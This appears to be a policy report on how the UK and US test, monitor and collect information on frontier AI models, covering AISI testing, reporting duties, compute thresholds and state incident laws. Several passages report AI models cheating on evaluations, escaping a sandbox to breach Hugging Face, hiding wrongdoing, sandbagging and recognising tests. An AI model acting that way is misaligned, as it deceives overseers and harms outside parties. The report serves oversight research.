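The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on research into more than 30 systems. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. But AISI has no legal power to demand a model and depends on the goodwill of companies that are mostly American.

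In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems first, and that it wanted US testing to come before UK testing "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic appears to have complied. It announced that Claude Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and UK AISI did not receive it.

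British officials played down the effect of the request. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* quotes a government statement that UK AISI was still working closely with Washington and both companies. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported that Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. UK AISI has since tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which suggests that the request delayed its access to Anthropic's models but did not end it. A delay still matters because companies may release models only a few weeks after deploying them internally.

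| | CAISI agreements | Order 14409 framework | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to submit a model | The company | The company, under some pressure | The company, which the White House has asked to wait for US tests |
| Risks tested | National security | Cyber capability | Cyber, chemistry, biology and the model's own behaviour |
| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Before and after release |
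| What the public learns | Little since June 2026 | Nothing, unless a company or official volunteers it | Published reports on selected tests |

The United States could also lose from the request. British testers have shared results with American ones since at least 2024, and a second team with different methods can find what the first team missed. Now that CAISI's reports have stopped, the best government assessment of an American model available to members of Congress may be a British one.

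The British arrangement also shows how testing can lead to other information. In a letter to the prime minister, published on November 30, the institute drew on its tests and on figures shared by OpenAI and Anthropic, which the business magazine Inc. Russia summarised. In August, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 percent of Anthropic's research tasks, compared with less than 1 percent in February. Each OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days of work a day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Tests of finished models could not have produced these figures, but much of the data came from the companies' own estimates, which the institute could not fully check.

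Prime Minister Andy Burnham soon read the letter's conclusion to a parliamentary committee and called for an international agreement, according to The Standard's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them.

### What a test can miss

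Testers can examine only what a developer gives them, so even a long list of evaluations does not show how many models the developer kept back. UK AISI raised this problem in the same letter, warning that companies may never release some of their strongest models.

Even a thorough evaluation goes out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. An official who saw GPT-5.6 Sol fail Zero Energy every time might have concluded that AI could not yet carry out such attacks, and would have been wrong within two months. De Mooy notes that further training can also change what a tested model can do, even when that training needs relatively little computing power. Tests go out of date too. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy the first time UK AISI gave it the task, and a test that every new model passes can no longer be used to tell which of them is more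 dangerous.

Testers also mainly find what they look for. A benchmark of hacking ability would not have revealed that a Claude model would send the Philadelphia police a false murder tip, because the task required no hacking. De Mooy raises a related problem. Companies increasingly use groups of AI agents that share information and tools, and testing one model alone may not reveal how a group will behave.

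Tests can understate a model's ability if the testers do too little elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability, for example by giving it better tools, more computing time or a skilled human partner. Anyone who later puts in more effort may get better results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes UK AISI's advice to read its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". The institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which may be the more immediate danger.

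Cheating, by contrast, pushes scores up. UK AISI tested five leading models 475 times each, and all five tried to cheat, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). They looked up answers online, worked around network restrictions and probed the evaluation software. When asked afterwards, models admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time. One model, given a task that a design mistake had made impossible, ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. Testers who rely on the final score may credit a model with a skill it doesn't have, so someone has to read the records of what it did.

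### Models that suspect a test

A more awkward problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The model may then behave better than it usually does, and the test would reveal little about its usual behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which looks for conduct that the developer doesn't want, such as deception or sabotage.

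The 96 percent figure measures suspicion, and a suspicious model does not necessarily behave differently. Anthropic has tried to measure the effect more directly with tools that read a model's internal states. In 43 percent of the test records for Mythos 5.2, the tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) discusses these results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of which way the awareness pushed those choices, or how far. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell whether to trust the company's safety results more or less.

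Tests can make models look worse than they are, although one might expect models to behave better when they think they are being watched. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reasoned about what was expected of them in a test, and that respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests could still rank them. This was one study of one kind of behaviour, by a company examining its own models, and officials would be unwise to assume that tests always understate how well models behave.

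Anthropic's 2026 risk report raises the possibility of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* explains that a person could instruct a model to do this, or the model could choose to do it to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Sandbagging on human instruction matters particularly for government testing, because a dishonest company could submit a model trained to fail. No evidence suggests that any company has done so.

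Test awareness weakens some results more than others. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, whether or not it believed the exercise was a test. A failure is weaker evidence of inability, because the model may instead have lacked the right tools or the inclination to succeed. Good behaviour in an alignment test is the hardest result to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but said that it could not rule out an effect of test awareness and had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

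Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, and Anthropic now builds some of its scenarios from records of real internal work. Testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, though this may become less useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. For now, a government should give more weight to a test that found a danger than to one that found none.

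### Published criteria and the case for secrecy

Critics of the American framework mostly accept the testing but object that its rules are not public. De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, calls pre-release security review reasonable in principle. She argues that a developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will want to review it. She wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the maximum length of a review, the criteria for choosing trusted partners and a way to appeal. If a review runs past the maximum length, in her view, the company should be free to release the model unless officials cite a specific legal power to stop it.

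Secret rules can also favour the companies that already know them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, made a similar request in a letter to the White House. A small developer that has never seen the rules could build a dangerous model without realising that the government would want to examine it, and officials would then miss the kind of company they know least about.

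There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Detailed test results could tell an attacker which systems a model can break into and how. If the test questions became public, they could end up in the training data of new models, and a high score would then reflect memory more than ability. A company that knew the exact threshold could also train a model to score just below it. Uncertainty about the threshold may also lead some developers to approach the government sooner, since the order lets them ask whether a model qualifies. The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about many frontier models would attract hackers, which gives officials reason to limit who can see the material and perhaps how much they collect.

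These arguments are good reasons to classify test materials and technical findings, but much weaker reasons to hide the rules of the process. De Mooy points to older export controls, for which the government published clear technical limits, such as encryption key length, but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, officials could publish a threshold for the computing used in training and treat it as a first screen. De Mooy warns against relying on it alone, because more efficient methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing.

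She also wants annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Congress could use those figures to see whether companies were taking part, and an attacker would learn little from them. Several senators have written to the administration asking for information about the framework, and some bills would make testing mandatory.

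## US federal reporting duties and powers to demand information

The US government has required frontier developers to report on their models only once, under an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Since then, federal officials have depended on testing agreements, voluntary disclosures by companies, and general powers to demand documents. Those powers are a poor substitute for a standing duty to report, because officials have to know what to ask for, while a standing duty applies even when no one suspects a problem.

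### The reporting duty of 2023

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from companies developing a "dual-use foundation model" or that had shown they intended to develop one. The term covers large general-purpose models that could be very good at dangerous tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping a novice make a biological weapon.

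These companies had to report on current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how they protected both. They also had to hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and explain what they had done in response. Anyone who owned a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, even if they trained no models.

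The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, 88 days after President Biden signed the executive order on AI. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) reported that developers were starting to give the government safety test results before releasing their models. A department spokesperson would not say which companies had to comply, and the answers are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much officials learned.

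In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to turn the survey into a routine. Under its draft rule, in the Federal Register (2024), reporting would have worked as follows:

1. By April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 each year, a company emails BIS a notice of any qualifying training run or computing cluster that it plans for the next six months.
2. BIS sends detailed questions, and the company has 30 days to answer them.
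3. If the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit them. It has seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. A company with nothing new to report confirms this every quarter, and can stop after seven such quarters in a row.

The rule would have told officials about models well before release, and even before training began. It would also have covered models that a company never meant to sell, because training triggered the duty to report. BIS would have written the questions, and the underlying law allowed it to inspect records and take sworn testimony. No later federal arrangement combines all of these features. The rule's main weakness was its quarterly timetable, which would have let a company that decided on a training run on April 16 wait until July 15 to report it and until mid-August to answer questions about it.

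BIS never finished the rule. In November 2024, AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). The Congressional Research Service notes that Trump revoked the whole order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148. The January 2024 survey is therefore the only known result of the reporting duty.

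Industry groups had argued that a government review would slow innovation, but the rule would not have made any company wait for approval. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and that reporting would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about two months' work for one person at each. Even if BIS had underestimated the work several times over, reporting would have cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

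The worry about leaks was better founded. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. The law forbids officials to publish what companies submit unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. That protects companies against deliberate disclosure but not hackers, and BIS planned to receive the first notices by email.

The most serious objection concerned legal authority. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about whether American industry can supply the country's defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, criticised the use of this law in an order prompted by much broader worries, including discrimination and lost jobs. BIS replied in its proposal that arms manufacturers would soon build these models into their products, so the government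 had to know which models existed and whether they were reliable and secure, and had to prepare for enemies who used them.

The Act explicitly allows studies of industry's capabilities, and Commerce had long surveyed other industries under it, so the one-off survey probably had a sound legal basis. A permanent duty to report on matters such as whether a model can copy itself is further from the law's original purpose. Trump revoked the order before a court had to decide whether the Act allowed such a duty.

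### What the 10^26 threshold counts

The order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

Anyone who knows two facts about a model can estimate the computing used to train it:

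training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^12 active parameters, meaning those it uses for any one token, on 2 × 10^13 tokens:

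6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

The model is 20 percent over the threshold, so the company reports it. A few months later, the company trains the same model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. This takes another 3 × 10^25 operations and makes the model much better at hacking. The BIS rule counted this later work as training, but it required a notice only for a "training run" above 10^26 operations. The second run is well below that on its own, and the rule did not explain whether a company should add successive runs together.

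The order itself set the threshold by the amount of computing used to train a model, which fits a running total better. But a running total would not have helped here either, because it would have risen from 1.2 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^26 without crossing a new threshold.

If better methods let a second company build an equally capable model with half the computing, it uses 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, and never has to report. Operations spent on running a model don't count towards the threshold either, even though a model often does better when it has more time to work on a problem.

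These gaps mattered less for the largest developers than one would expect from the arithmetic. Those companies train models of this size often enough that they would have filed notices regularly, and BIS could have used its follow-up questions to ask about anything relevant to safety or national security, including later training. The threshold mainly determined which companies had to answer questions, and it was most likely to miss an efficient newcomer that officials knew little about.

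*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the reliance on computing thresholds. Supporters of thresholds mostly accept that they are crude. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026, keeps the 10^26 threshold but calls it an "imperfect proxy" for capability. ARI wants a regulator to review the number on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do. Computing has the advantage that a company can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. The European Union uses a threshold ten times lower.

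### Powers to demand information

Revoking the order left the government's general powers as they were. Four of them could produce information about frontier AI.

| Power | Who can use it | What it can reach | How fast it works | How a company can resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders | The FTC | Documents and testimony about competition or harm to consumers | Weeks to months; companies had 45 days to answer in 2024 | Ask the FTC to narrow the demand, or refuse and make it go to court |
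| Congressional letters and subpoenas | Any member can write a letter; committees can issue subpoenas | Any subject on which Congress could legislate | Days if the company cooperates, years if it fights | Ignore a letter; negotiate over a subpoena or risk contempt proceedings |
| Defense Production Act surveys | The president, who has delegated the power to Commerce | Records, premises and sworn testimony relevant to national defence | About three months in 2024 | Argue in court that national defence does not require the information |
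| Securities filings | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Facts that would matter to a reasonable investor | Before a company sells shares to the public, then quarterly, with some events due in four business days | Use general wording, or decide that a fact is not important enough to investors |

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about how large investments by cloud companies affected the developers they funded, including decisions about new products. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC's current inquiry into AI companies is about harm to consumers. The agency confirmed the inquiry on September 30, 2026, after it had reportedly been under way for months, according to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of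 AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

About two weeks later the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported. The demands cover documents on safety incidents and safeguards as well as marketing material. The FTC also plans to question the companies' top executives, according to an Axios source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

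Demands like these can reach internal records that no company would publish, such as messages showing when staff first noticed a problem. But they arrive late, as when OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had attacked Hugging Face and the demands went out in October. The FTC also has to connect its questions to unfair or deceptive business practices. That is easy when a model breaks into someone else's computer or a company exaggerates its safeguards, but much harder when an unreleased model is just very capable.

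Congress can ask about almost anything, including unreleased models. A letter from a single member has no legal force, though a company that hopes to influence legislation has good reason to reply. Subpoenas usually need the support of the majority party. If a company refuses to comply with one, the dispute can outlast the two-year Congress in which it began. Committees can publish what they receive, which gives companies a reason to offer a briefing instead of documents.

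The Defense Production Act would give officials the most useful access. The president could order another survey at any time without a new executive order on AI, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act. The Commerce Department could send a few precise questions to half a dozen companies and ask about models still in training. Wilfully refusing to answer is a crime. The main obstacle is political, since the administration has preferred voluntary arrangements.

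Securities law is a new source of information because the leading developers are only now preparing to sell shares to the public. Hoefer (2026) noted in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic filed a registration statement with the SEC in October 2026. SEC staff can ask for more detail before a company lists its shares, and investors can sue over false statements, so companies check these filings more carefully than blog posts.

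The SEC's test for disclosure is whether a fact matters to investors. A public company must report a serious cyberattack on its own systems within four business days of deciding that it is material, and the theft of a frontier model's weights would almost certainly be material. But the company might disclose a model's unexpected skill at designing pathogens only in a general sentence about risk, because rivals and foreign governments also read its filings.

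### Incident reporting and the Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 the administration began to demand information about incidents without first creating a legal duty to provide it. An Anthropic model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, using the real form instead of a practice copy. In response, the White House Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had announced days earlier, said that AI companies must report such incidents immediately. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the Force had not explained how it would monitor compliance or what would happen to a company that did not report.

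On October 16, NIST, NSA and CISA gave companies a more precise idea of what to report. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, the ninth of which is to notify the government. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An agent that tampers with its own monitoring inside the company's network would meet this definition, even if no outsider noticed.

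The agencies also want to hear about near-misses, events that could easily have become incidents. Hoefer argues that this matters because a single strange event is easy to dismiss, while a collection of reports can show which safeguards keep failing. In the guidance, the agencies also ask companies to investigate the root causes of incidents and to keep logs that nobody can alter. Without these logs, an official has to accept the company's account of what its agent did.

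The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a webpage that the agent reads. That makes sense for studying how models behave on their own, but the victim suffers the same damage either way. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, raises this objection and adds that the guidance is written for developers and offers little to the organisations their agents break into. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised behaviour between July and October, about half of which affected an outsider. The executive counts more than 80 by including other documented cases.

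Whether reporting becomes compulsory depends partly on the Force's review. Its charter covers the government's existing mechanisms for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The Force has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due in the first half of February 2027. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and leader of the Force, has cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. But the charter calls for improvements "under existing authorities". Without a new statute, a compulsory scheme would have to rest on something like the Defense Production Act, which would revive the old argument about that law's scope.

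Scott Kupor, the Force's vice chair, has also argued that the government should be able to verify companies' safety claims. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggests that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check compliance. So far the companies have acted only on the internal part of that idea. After a meeting with officials in early December, they were due to hire auditors by the end of the year and convene their oversight committees by January 31, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci*.

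The Force's structure may make companies less candid. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reported that the Force set up three committees at its first meeting. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, leads the reporting committee and is designing a system through which companies would give "early warnings". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, leads the law enforcement committee while the FTC is investigating two of the companies that would send those warnings. Hoefer observes that a candid report shows what engineers knew and when, which is also what a prosecutor wants to establish.

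ARI proposes promising companies that they won't be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone, though they would remain liable for any harm they caused. This seems a fair compromise, but a cautious lawyer would still want to know whether the FTC could read the report.

### Proposals for a new federal duty

Congress could settle the question of authority by passing a law, and has several proposals to choose from. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. They later split it so that different committees could work on it at once. The safety rules are now in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies as H.R. 9925.

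Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, has introduced a narrower bill, which the Gladewater Mirror summarises in *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. In June, OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), and ARI followed in August.

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Publish information and risk plans, report safety incidents, and submit to outside verification | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July |
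| AI Incident Reporting Act | Report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to Commerce within seven days of discovery | Introduced in the House |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Let CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, report incidents, and share measurements of how far AI is speeding up AI research | A company's proposal |
| ARI's blueprint | Meet binding federal safety standards, undergo government examination, and file confidential reports on the automation of AI research every quarter and within four business days of a major change | An advocacy group's proposal |

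Neither bill was close to becoming law by mid-September. The House Science Committee had approved 11 bills from the Obernolte and Trahan package in July, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a combined bill could get a vote in December. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

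Moran's bill would require companies to report the discovery of a dangerous cyber capability, so Commerce could have had a report on GPT-6 Astra by August 14, 2026, a week after OpenAI's preliminary evidence and almost three weeks before the launch. In the most serious cases, Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours. But the duty applies only to models that Commerce has already designated as dangerous enough, and officials may not know that a new model exists until the company reports it. The bill would therefore work best if Commerce designated a whole class of models in advance.

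OpenAI's blueprint would have required the company to submit Astra for evaluation before public release, but the blueprint's duty to report incidents applies to "deployed models". If "deployed" means released, that duty would not have covered the experimental internal model that broke into the Australian health portal two weeks after OpenAI published the blueprint. Internal models would instead be assessed periodically by CAISI-certified outside experts. These assessments would give officials a general picture of what companies use internally, but probably would not alert them promptly to a particular failure.

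ARI's plan centers on binding federal safety standards, with government examiners to check that companies meet them. It explicitly covers internal deployment. Companies would also have a separate duty to report on the automation of AI research, on a timetable borrowed from securities law. They would report figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing that goes to autonomous research and the proportion of AI output that a human reviews. OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred to publish estimates of how many hours of human work the AI replaces, but under the plan these would only supplement the auditable figures. The rise in agents' work at OpenAI between June and August would probably have required a report within days, although ARI leaves the regulator to define which changes are major enough to require one.

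All of these plans need workable definitions. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary named after OpenAI's blueprint, doubts that these will come quickly. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents it covers. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, suggests defining incidents separately for each model. Before releasing a model, the company would write a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, which the company would have to report within 24 hours. A company could reduce its duties by making vague claims, so someone in government would have to read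 the argument first.

Khan's other main criticism is that OpenAI's mandatory evaluation may not bind anyone. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. An understaffed CAISI would therefore miss models that arrived when it was busiest. OpenAI's argument for a deadline is reasonable, since a release shouldn't wait indefinitely because an agency has too few staff. Officials would still learn something from an evaluation without a veto, and the company would have to publish the findings and its response. Anthropic's rival plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

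Khan also notes that under OpenAI's plan companies would write their own transparency reports and decide what to redact. A simple, inexpensive remedy is to have companies file the full version with a regulator, who could then check what the public version left out.

### The price of a federal law

In return for federal rules, the companies want preemption, under which federal law overrides state law. In March 2025 Google asked the administration to support preemption and avoid "overbroad disclosure requirements", according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. OpenAI's blueprint would also override state laws that deal with the same frontier risks. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would block state laws on how companies build AI models, and the ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New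 York and Illinois would be "federalized".

Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported that critics of the draft argue states would lose the ability to pass stronger safety rules. Supporters reply that one national standard is clearer for companies and that the most serious risks don't stop at state borders. Both arguments have merit, but Khan identifies a more immediate danger, which is that officials would receive less information than they do now until CAISI is ready. Congress can cancel state laws on the day it passes a bill, while CAISI may need years to develop the tests and hire the staff that would replace them.

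ARI would avoid that gap by letting federal compliance satisfy a state requirement only where the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well. Companies would have less certainty, because they might have to argue state by state that the rules are equivalent. The approach is still safer for a government that wants to know what frontier models can do, because a state duty would continue until a federal one replaced it.

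## US state reporting laws, tested on the Hugging Face breach

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. Only California's was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during testing. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach.

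### What developers must send to the states

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reached its final form in March 2026. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6. Hugging Face disclosed the breach ten days later.

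The three laws cover the same companies. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, which the 2024 federal draft rule left unclear. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the states can fine only the large ones for failing to do so.

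| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
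| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Otherwise it files a report that can be very short, with the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' reporting forms also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

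Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and can do so in a system card. These requirements make existing voluntary practice mandatory. The laws also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so officials have some reason to trust system cards more than before.

Outsiders have little evidence of how firmly California enforces its reporting law, SB 53. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this and that the state Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The fine for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, so a company probably has more to fear from the publicity.

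New York and Illinois, unlike California, also require large developers to register. They must tell the state who owns them, name three people officials can contact, and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme.

### Summaries of internal risk

The laws also require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. This duty routinely covers unreleased models, whereas incident reports cover them only when something has gone badly wrong, and published risk summaries are not due until a company makes a model available to others. In California, companies submit the internal-use summaries confidentially through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

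The company has a lot of control over what it sends and when. In California it can replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by informing the office in writing, whereas the agencies in New York and Illinois have to agree to a change. None of the laws lists what a summary must contain. The duty also applies to "any assessment", so a company that hasn't done an assessment doesn't have to send a summary.

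The safety framework partly closes that last gap. It must describe how the company assesses the risks of internal use, and the state can fine a company that does not follow its own framework. But the company writes the framework, so it still decides how often and how thoroughly it assesses those risks. Illinois will not require frameworks until 2028, a year after the duty to send summaries begins there.

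Officials could learn from a summary that a company was using an unreleased model with serious hacking ability. The summary would not have to mention lesser misbehaviour, because the assessments concern only catastrophes. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's summaries gave California any warning before July, because the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 also does not list them among the documents that officials may pass to the federal government.

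### The definition of a critical safety incident

All three laws define a critical safety incident as any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
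4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

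Deception is therefore the only thing a developer must report before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, these laws would require the developer to tell the state only if someone was injured as a result, however dangerous the model. SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a slightly broader definition, which also counts a theft of weights that leads to property damage.

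### The July 2026 breach

On July 16 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems. In its notice, which Willison quotes, the company described the model behind the attack as "still not known". On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and confined the models to an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal-only research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable public model.

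Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face could have filed a report through California's portal, which is also open to the public. But because it could not have named the model or the developer, it could have told the state only that an unknown AI agent had attacked it.

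### Whether OpenAI had to report it

The breach injured nobody and caused limited financial damage, so only the deception category could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) examines each element of that category and finds it uncertain whether the breach meets it.

They first asked whether the models had deceived their developer. The models had got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But deception is hard to define for an AI agent, and the models may simply have used every means available to finish the task. At the time, the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

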